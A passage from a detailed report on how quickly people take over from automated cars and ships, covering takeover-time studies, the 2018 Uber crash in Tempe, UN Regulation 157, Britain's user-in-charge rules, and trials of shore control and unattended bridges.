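Practice had a large effect. After just one takeover, drivers were about a second faster at the next, whether it came in the same session or the following one. It is unclear how much of this gain would last through several months without a takeover request, and more reliable automation will make those gaps longer. If skills fade without use, as Bainbridge argued, little of the gain may last. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed in other tasks.

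Adding up the rows of the table would not reliably predict a particular driver's time. Liang and colleagues count 23 factors and stress that they are closely connected, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. For example, holding a phone might delay a driver more in dense traffic than on an empty road.

### How the time available changes the response

The largest increase in the table comes from the time budget itself. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier studies and found the following averages for the most common time budgets:

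| Time budget (seconds) | Mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 2.69 |
| 7 | 3.04 |

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can act from how fast they are motivated to act. A driver with seconds to spare checks the mirrors and shifts into a better seating position before taking over. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the system's design, and researchers cannot treat a single measurement as a fixed human limit.

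A fast response can also be a bad one. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers who had 5 seconds to take over braked and swerved much harder than manual drivers facing the same accident, with accelerations averaging 6.81 m/s² against 2.89. Drivers given 7 seconds took over more slowly but less abruptly, averaging 5.67 m/s², though this was still well above the 1.78 of the corresponding manual group. Only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot, although they did not know the lane was empty.

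Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into the predicted takeover time and a buffer in which the driver can complete the manoeuvre. The eleven studies in their table recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these budgets allow 2.65 seconds for the driver to take the first deliberate action and leave a buffer of 6.00 seconds. Even these budgets may be too short, because in eight of the studies the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tested, so they did not find out whether more time would have helped.

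Giving drivers more time may help only up to a point. Liang and colleagues propose an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, peak, and then slowly decline. A driver who gets a request long before anything is visibly wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The improvement is well supported, but the decline is much less certain, and nobody has yet fitted the curve to data. Much of the supposed decline concerns comfort and efficiency, and preferences differ. In one study, elderly participants preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

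The review's preferred solution is an adaptive time budget, based on sensor estimates of how long the driver will need on that road. This is sensible, but the system would have to allow for the fact that a longer budget will itself lengthen the takeover. It would also have to detect hazards far enough ahead to offer the extra time. Zhang and colleagues would put engineering effort into longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles, and do not think a low mean takeover time should necessarily be a goal.

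### From the first touch to stable control

Drivers given 5 or 7 seconds to take over look up at the road within a second, on average, and have their hands on the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. They first consciously brake or steer after 2 to 4 seconds. Most takeover studies stop timing at this point, although the driver may still know little about the surrounding traffic.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, kept measuring for a full minute after the automation switched off. They analysed 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway with gentle curves. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, so the drivers could predict it. On another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. The researchers recorded how much the car wandered within its lane, how many small steering corrections the driver made,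 and how much of the time the driver looked at the centre of the road.

The drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds. Corrections then rose sharply and settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. This delay was similar on both drives, but visual attention differed more. When the automation had switched off because they were looking elsewhere, drivers took 15 to 20 seconds to return their eyes to the centre of the road, and their glances remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. After a predictable switch-off, their attention was steadier from the start.

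The participants still had some control during those 40 seconds. They kept the car on the motorway throughout, and no obstacle forced them to hurry. Steering corrections measure control, but eye movements measure awareness only indirectly, since someone can stare at the road without understanding what the traffic is about to do. Still, the participants took more than ten times as long to regain stable control as drivers in an emergency study typically take to first respond. A system that counts a takeover as complete when it detects hands on the wheel or a touch of the brake could give full responsibility to someone who is not yet ready for it.

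### How far to trust the numbers

Nearly all of these measurements come from simulators. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 5 used a real car. Drivers in a simulator may be slower because they know they cannot get hurt. In the comparison by Eriksson and colleagues, the median unhurried takeover took 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the motorway. But the motorway drivers had also received extra training, had a safety driver beside them and could switch modes with a stalk by the steering wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen.

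Eriksson and colleagues argue that simulators still get relative differences right, citing a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of times. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they sorted both sets from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two lists in ascending order will nearly always correlate strongly. The correlation supports the claim that both distributions have a similar shape, including the long tail, but not the claim that a change which slows people in the simulator will slow them equally on the road.

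Takeover times in road tests of automated cars are even shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and Google reported 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers. A test driver's job is to watch the automation and expect it to fail, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary owner who is reading the news would take over.

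Other features of the experiments probably make people look faster than they would be in daily life. Volunteers are rested enough to take part and know that something is likely to happen. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, and even one repetition shortens response times by about a second. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got a request every 30 to 45 seconds, whereas on a daily commute the automation may have worked for months. Anticipation shortens response times by roughly another half second.

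Some of these biases lengthen the measured times and others shorten them, and nobody knows their net effect. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute times, because a hand-held tablet will also delay drivers' responses on a real road, even if not by exactly 1.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish a generally safe time budget, which is a problem for anyone who has to write a minimum warning time into law.

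### What applies to ships

A person taking over a ship goes through the same stages as a driver. They have to notice the request, leave what they were doing, look at the situation, understand it, choose an action, carry it out and then regain steady control. The factors that affect a driver's response time also have counterparts at sea. A remote operator busy with another vessel is like the driver using a tablet, and an officer asleep in a cabin is a more extreme case of the driver with closed eyes. Dense traffic will make it harder to choose an action at sea too. A purely visual request is a poor idea in either setting. An operator who has not had a real takeover for a year has lost the benefit of recent practice.

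The time budget should affect takeover times on ships as it does in cars. An officer who has twenty minutes will probably, and rightly, use some of them to check the radar and the chart before touching anything. Equally competent officers will then have different takeover times in trials that allow two minutes and trials that allow twenty. Ship designers have the same reason as car designers to plan for the people who take longest.

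Takeover times measured in drivers do not transfer to ships. A driver is already at the controls of the only vehicle they are responsible for, with the road in view and the hazard usually straight ahead. A ship's officer may have to walk to the bridge, and a remote operator may first have to find out which ship needs help. In a car, braking is often a useful first response even before the driver understands much, because it reduces speed at once and gives them more time. A large ship cannot stop quickly, and a hasty turn may create a new risk of collision with another vessel, so the operator has more to work out before acting.

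Drivers' takeover times can't be converted into times for remote ship operators with a simple multiplier. In Merat and colleagues' study, drivers spent much of the 35 to 40 seconds steadying the steering, which a remote operator who only sets a new heading may not have to do. But she may need far longer than a driver to understand the traffic. The estimate that a shore operator needs under a minute is based partly on car experiments, and the times are the part of the road research least likely to hold at sea.

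## The Tempe crash and the road laws on takeover

In most of those experiments, drivers got a takeover request several seconds before they had to act. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, warned its safety driver 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, and declined to charge Uber. Nobody had settled beforehand how much responsibility a safety driver should carry. An international regulation and a British statute are later attempts to settle that question for ordinary users of automated cars.

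### What the system detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing. The safety driver's job was to watch the road and the system, and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the system's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

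| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | No change |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
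| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system detected an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | An alert sounded as the system began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The same | Vasquez turned the wheel, which switched the system off |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

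The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, although she was walking steadily across the road. It also had no built-in assumption that people might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

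Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a very abrupt change in braking. When the system detected one, it waited a second to check the hazard or let the driver take over, but it did not alert the driver during that second. If the danger remained, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

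This left a time budget of practically zero, while even the fastest group average in the road experiments was 0.69 seconds. The alert could not have helped any driver, so only a driver who had already seen Herzberg could have prevented the crash.

### Where the driver was looking

A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put her personal phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

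Streaming records show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that operators used to communicate with the driving system, but its log recorded no input from her at the time. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee (Newsday, 2023), which would also mean she was not looking at the road.

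The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just after Herzberg had entered the lane next to its own. The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped short of her if an attentive driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. This estimate looks slightly cautious, because the agency appears to have subtracted the time needed to stop from the time to impact at an unchanged speed, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The agency's figures for distance and braking give about 2.6 seconds.

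Professional test drivers took over in just over a second on average in manufacturers' road tests, so the test driver in Tempe would probably have stopped in time if she had been watching the road. But she would have had little time to spare. She would have had to spot a person in dark clothes at night without a takeover request, and ordinary drivers in the takeover studies needed 2.72 seconds on average even though most of them got a request. The NTSB's finding that an attentive driver would "likely" have avoided the crash or reduced its severity seems about right.

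### What Uber had chosen

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well Volvo's system would have performed, but the results of tests by Thatcham Research with a real car and a dummy broadly agreed with it.

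Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who could record events on a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The job now required the driver to look away from the road from time to time, and she had no colleague beside her to notice if she picked up a phone.

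Uber could have noticed Vasquez's glances, because the camera that recorded them was there for supervisors to check. But supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

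She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Such a record encourages automation complacency, the NTSB's term for poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants. Uber relied on its drivers to stay vigilant but did very little to help them do so. It had told them to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, but it had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

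After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's safety systems running. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerted both driver and supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. When Uber simulated the crash with its updated software, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. These changes suggest that the company could have solved much of the problem earlier, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, which makes false alarms easier to tolerate.

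The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone was distracting her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency; Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Green, a critic of the report, objects that it inexplicably names Vasquez as the cause after its own analysis shows how a driver's vigilance inevitably fades on a route that has gone smoothly dozens of times. Green's objection goes too far, since streaming a show for the whole trip is more than a lapse of vigilance. But the ranking of causes does matter, because reporters and a prosecutor could cite the finding about the driver as the main cause even though the NTSB does not assign legal fault.

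### The prosecution

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had a conflict of interest because the county had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to Jones Day (2019). They passed the case to Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but gave no reasons. This conclusion removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video of the collision probably did not show the scene accurately. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

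In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Street safety advocates complained that the charge left out her employer and the designers of the car and the dangerous road, according to Streetsblog USA (2020). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually without a second employee in the car. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez's one job was to keep her eyes on the road. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed these arguments.

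### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that after accidents like this one, a human operator who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that should have kept running, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from the level in a tank, which was misleading.

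Elish writes about how the public perceives blame, not about legal liability, though she expects these perceptions to influence the law. She does not find a moral crumple zone in every automated accident. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. She does find one in the Tempe crash. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver. Elish doubts that it was reasonable to expect a safety driver to do that job at all.

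Whether Vasquez had "limited control" depends on what control means. She could have switched the system off at any moment by braking or steering. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had no misleading instruments, and she would probably have seen Herzberg in time if she had been looking. Her training had covered the phone ban and pedestrians who cross in unexpected places. On these facts, she had far more control than the people in Elish's other examples.

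The better argument for Elish's view is that people cannot sustain this kind of attention for long, and Uber should have known it. Uber had already caught 18 drivers using phones, even though supervisors seldom checked, which supports the argument. But Uber employed 254 drivers in Tempe alone, so those cases do not show that everyone did it. A predictable failure can also be somebody's fault. Even though most people could not watch an uneventful road perfectly for a whole shift, they could choose not to play a television show during it.

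The concept therefore explains how blame was distributed better than it explains Vasquez's part in the crash. She deserved blame for looking away, but Uber had built an operation in which one person looking away was enough to kill somebody, and it faced no criminal charge. Elish's definition would fit much better if a driver had watched the road all evening, missed Herzberg in the dark and then stood trial for not reacting to a 0.2-second warning.

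### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the technical requirements for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). The first version allowed up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement.

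The system must do all the driving while it is on, including coping with failures. It must also be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. Any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else must switch off as soon as the demand begins, according to the regulation's introduction in the copy on MarkLines. The takeover then proceeds as follows:

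- If the system can foresee that it will have to stop driving, for example at the end of a motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to bring the car to a halt before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.
- The system keeps driving while it waits. After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning must become more intense and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
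- If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². This may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began.

This pattern has two exceptions. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may start at once. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer to avoid it without waiting for the driver, so a delay like Uber's would not comply.

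The 10 seconds are the minimum time a driver normally gets before the car starts to stop by itself, and a demand may come earlier. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and then needs at least another 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop, braking at 4 m/s². At that speed, the demand therefore has to come at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre before a foreseeable event.

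The regulation governs the car's design, while national law determines whether a driver who misses the demand has committed an offence.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the legal role of user-in-charge. According to Taylor Wessing, this is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The authorisation must specify how to switch the feature on and off, and where and in what circumstances the vehicle can safely drive itself, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Every such vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer, which is responsible for how it drives.

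While the feature is engaged, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle is driven. *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) sets the main limit on this immunity. It does not apply to an act that takes place after two things have happened:

1. The vehicle has issued a transition demand in accordance with its authorisation requirements.
2. The transition period, which the demand gives the user for taking control, has ended.

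The Act requires a transition period long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but leaves the exact length to the authorisation requirements.

The immunity also covers some offences that occur after the user has taken over. If something the vehicle did while driving itself leads to an offence a moment later, the user stays immune unless her own driving after the takeover also contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. Without this rule, she could be held legally responsible for a danger the software created just before she took over.

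The immunity covers how the vehicle is driven, including its signals and lights. It does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so a user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence can still be prosecuted. Slaughter and May point out that someone who uses a vehicle in a dangerous state can be prosecuted too. A separate provision of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* can protect a user who relied on an authorisation that the government has since changed, suspended or withdrawn. These rules concern criminal law. Under a British statute from 2018, the insurer compensates the victims first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself.

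The immunity was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent in May 2024. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so British drivers apparently still could not rely on the immunity in early December 2026.

Vasquez would not have qualified for immunity even if Arizona had had the same law. She was testing an unfinished system that nobody had authorised as self-driving, and her job was to watch it. An authorised vehicle must be able to drive safely without someone watching, which justifies giving its user immunity for the way it drives. If an authorised car had done what Uber's did, its user would have kept her immunity, because no transition period had ended before the impact.

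### One takeover, second by second

Suppose the British immunity is in force and an authorised car is driving itself along a motorway at 70 mph (31 metres a second). Its user is reading a report on the car's screen. Heavy rain begins to affect the sensors, and the system issues a transition demand. The authorisation sets a transition period of 10 seconds, and the car also follows Regulation 157. If the user never responds, responsibility changes as follows.

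| Seconds after the demand | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The car drives and the user reads | The self-driving entity |
| 0 | The warning starts and the screen goes blank | The self-driving entity |
| 4 | The warning intensifies and the seat vibrates | The self-driving entity |
| 10 | The transition period ends and the car starts to brake | The user loses her immunity |
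| 10 to 18 | The car slows to a standstill in its lane | The user can be liable for driving offences |

Now suppose she takes the wheel at 7 seconds, three seconds before the period would have ended. She stops being the user-in-charge and becomes an ordinary driver. If the car had begun to drift towards a motorcyclist at 6 seconds and touches him at 7.5, she is still immune unless she made matters worse by driving carelessly in the half second after she took over. If she pulls out without looking at 9 seconds and hits another car, she is responsible for that collision.

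The scheme is most awkward in the eight seconds after the transition period ends, when software is still steering and braking but the law treats a person who may not have touched the controls as responsible for the driving. This looks like a moral crumple zone written into statute. The case for holding her responsible is that she accepted the role, had to remain able to respond and ignored an increasingly insistent warning for 10 seconds. If she kept her immunity whatever she did, she would have less reason to respond. The self-driving entity must also still answer for whether the car stops as its authorisation requires. But the strength of this case depends on how well the warning works and how long the transition period is.

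### The trouble with a fixed period

A fixed takeover period cannot suit every driver. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the road experiments, but one driver under no time pressure took more than 25 seconds. Even a driver who responds in time may need another half a minute to steer steadily.

Elish makes a related objection about aircraft. Under the certification standards she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is treated as the only faulty part, even when the problem lay in how person and machine worked together. A fixed period in road law could have the same effect, because investigators might look no further once a manufacturer showed that its car gave the full 10 seconds.

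Hazards vary as much as drivers do. A sensor may detect debris on the road only 4 seconds ahead, and no rule can extend that to a 10-second warning. Regulation 157 sensibly requires the car to respond to imminent collisions itself. Its approach when nobody takes over is less convincing, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a new hazard for everyone behind it.

Liang and colleagues propose instead a period that adapts to the driver and the road. A car could allow a drowsy driver 20 seconds and an alert one 8. That would suit drivers better, but the moment when criminal liability passes would then depend on a sensor's estimate of drowsiness, which the driver could not have checked at the time and a court might struggle to reconstruct. A fixed minimum is cruder, but engineers can test against it and drivers can learn it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the minimum, let the car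 give more time whenever conditions allow, and end the immunity only when the longer period runs out. The British Act seems to permit this, since it leaves the length of the period to the authorisation requirements.

The phrase "in the circumstances" will also give courts some room for judgement. A careful driver who took the wheel one second ago cannot know as much about the traffic as one who has been driving for an hour. How much allowance a court would make for that is unknown, because the provision has not yet been tested in practice.

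None of these rules applies directly to ships. IMO's MASS Code sets no fixed warning period, and maritime law governs liability. The closest parallel in the British Act to a ship with nobody on board is a vehicle in "no-user-in-charge" mode, which may travel empty or carry only passengers or freight. SHMA explains that such a vehicle must have a licensed operator to oversee it as well as a self-driving entity. The operator is an organisation with continuing duties, so responsibility for overseeing the vehicle does not rest solely on the employee at the screen when an alarm sounds.

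## How long it takes to take over a ship

There is little evidence on which to base a minimum warning time for ships. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on drivers taking over cars, but only a handful on people taking over ships. The most detailed figures in minutes come from captains' memories.

### When an officer calls the master

For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), four researchers at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland used an online questionnaire to ask 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge. They reasoned that, to its master, a crewed ship is already something like an automated one. It sails without him until the officer of the watch calls him, and he may arrive without knowing why or how urgent the matter is. Thirty-eight of the masters had answered emergency calls, about 11 each over their careers.

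On average, the masters thought they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. More experienced masters did not give shorter times (correlation −0.007). Nine of the 47 said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency, during which a container ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles.

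The masters also reported that in their most recent emergency they took an average of 3.2 minutes to take over, with a time budget of 10.3 minutes. In the most stressful call of their careers, they took an average of 3.1 minutes, with a time budget of 8.1 minutes. They apparently hurried to the bridge at the same pace in both cases and judged the urgency once there.

The five spare minutes in the worst case are less reassuring than they sound, because averages hide the calls that came too late and a master who lost his ship is less likely to appear in such a survey. The researchers suspect that officers often call the master late when a collision threatens. Masters most often named close encounters as their most stressful calls, even though they have handled many of them.

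The masters found officers more helpful than alarms. Of the 37 who rated their most stressful call, 27 said the officer's handover was effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages, and 11 called these ineffective. An officer can explain things that no display was designed to show. The officer also keeps steering while the master climbs the stairs, so somebody who knows the situation is always on the bridge. On an uncrewed ship, the software would have to both explain the situation and keep steering during the handover.

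These are estimates from memory by a small group of volunteers. They include the time to walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console would not need. The survey cannot separate walking time from thinking time, so nobody can subtract the walk to get a figure for shore control.

### Experiments with shore operators

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most systematic experiment on shore control, run at the Shore Control Lab of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). In it, 32 volunteers, some of them professional navigators and the others video game players, supervised simulated autonomous ferries. Each volunteer faced two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the volunteer had to notice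 the problem and step in unprompted.

The researchers varied five conditions:

| Condition | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | An effect on boredom, but little on performance |
| Ferries to supervise | 1 or 3 | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
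| Decision support software | Present or absent | Worse performance without it |

The result on boredom is milder than Bainbridge's argument suggests. But half an hour is only about as long as people can sustain effective visual attention, and a night watch lasts for hours. In an earlier version of the study, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that monitoring time affected performance when combined with time pressure, and that gamers did better in some combinations. In the final version, no group performed better overall.

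Such shifts are unsurprising in an experiment of this size. Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, so each combination probably had one volunteer. Comparing one ferry with three then means comparing 16 people with 16 others, which can reveal a large effect. Examining two conditions at once divides the volunteers into groups of eight, which are too small to support many firm conclusions.

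Even the longer window of 60 seconds was short for a ship. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova and colleagues, 2024) suggest takeovers will take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. That would use up the entire shorter window in the ferry experiment, and is more than seven times the average takeover time for drivers.

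### How many ships one person can supervise

The MUNIN project's figure of six ships per operator was a design assumption, and the experiments so far give it little support. In the ferry experiment, performance already suffered with three ships. In the thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, written at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, 13 participants monitored one, three or six vessels. The system tested did not give them adequate awareness of more than one vessel. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions, and they report that most existing centres assign one operator to each vessel.

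The more ships an operator supervises, the more likely it is that one will have to wait for help. As a rough calculation, suppose each ship needs its operator once every ten hours on average, for 15 minutes at a time, and that these requests are independent. With three ships, about one request in twenty will arrive while the operator is dealing with another ship. With six, nearly one in eight will. The real figures could be much higher, because ships in the same fog or on the same failing satellite link will need the operator at the same time.

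Designers therefore plan for backup staff. In the MUNIN arrangement that Rødseth and Wennersberg describe, back-office operators take on incidents that the front-line operator cannot resolve quickly. The technology company Kongsberg Maritime has a similar plan, according to the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF. One shore crew monitors several vessels, and when one has a problem, the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another crew takes over some of them.

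A spare crew solves the shortage of operators but adds another handover, to people who may have seen nothing of the ship until then. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* and found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They distinguish backup operators, who follow the incoming information and judge whether to step in, from passive operators, who are on standby until the system alerts them. Assigning six ships to each operator looks much safer if the spare crew are backup operators, but it then costs more than the ratio suggests.

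### What an operator ashore loses

An officer on board can feel the ship heel, hear the engine note change and look all around through the windows. Lynch argues in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that operators without these physical cues will depend more on their technical systems and find decisions harder. In the simulator trials for *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six participants monitored and controlled uncrewed cargo ships through a prototype built on a normal bridge system. Problems with perception remained even though the researchers assumed that the components were reliable, which suggests that copying a good ship's bridge on shore is not enough to make a good control room.

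The radio link adds delay. A ship at 12 knots moves about 12 metres during a two-second delay, which hardly matters to an operator ordering a new heading in open water but matters a great deal to one steering the ship into a lock by hand.

The link can also fail completely, which MARIN treated as a critical concern in its study of remote navigation on inland waterways. It concluded that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless there is a reliable fallback. Inland vessels leave little time to regain control because the bank is always close. A ship could drift for hours in mid-ocean without hitting anything, but not in a strait.

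### Leaving the bridge empty for part of the voyage

Under a less radical plan, the crew stays on board but leaves the bridge unattended in open sea and clear weather. On many ships, the engine room is already unattended at times, and the duty engineer can rest in a cabin until an alarm sounds.

*Sailing into the future with periodically unmanned bridges* (Kaarstad, Holte and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first tests of leaving a ship's bridge empty for periods. Eight experienced navigators completed four scenarios in a full-mission bridge simulator, under both continuous watchkeeping and a periodically empty bridge. Performance, workload and situational awareness were broadly similar in the two conditions. The navigators may have been slightly better at foreseeing events when the bridge was sometimes empty, perhaps because they came to the traffic fresh, though the researchers call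 this tentative. With eight participants, the study could have detected only a very large difference. The navigators worried about whether the automation would detect its own failures and how quickly they could understand the situation again after an alarm.

More evidence may come from ALERT, an industry project that MARIN coordinates. It began in April 2026 and aims to find out whether periodically unattended bridges can improve safety, efficiency and working life. By June, its researchers had started analysing officers' tasks on the bridge, according to SWZ Maritime's *ALERT JIP researches unattended navigation spaces* (2026).

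An empty bridge should be compared with a real human watch, which is often poor. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) reports a simulator experiment at Newcastle University in which 60 seafarers each kept a 30-minute watch on a ship under autopilot while filling in a workbook. After 12.5 minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift, turning the ship to port by one degree a minute. The main compass display still showed the planned heading, just as the displays on the Royal Majesty had shown the planned track. The seafarers could find the true heading by checking a second gyrocompass.

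Only nine of the 60 participants noticed the fault before an alarm warned them that the ship had left its track. Nine more noticed afterwards, and 42 never did. The fastest took 6 minutes 39 seconds. Those who missed the fault scored slightly better on a test of situational awareness than those who caught it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that such tests may not measure the kind of awareness that matters in a failure.

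Before the watch, 30 participants had seen a five-minute video about complacency and overtrust in automation, and the other 30 had seen one about how the equipment works. Fifteen people in the first group noticed the fault, compared with three in the second. The participants went straight from the video to the simulator, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last until the next day.

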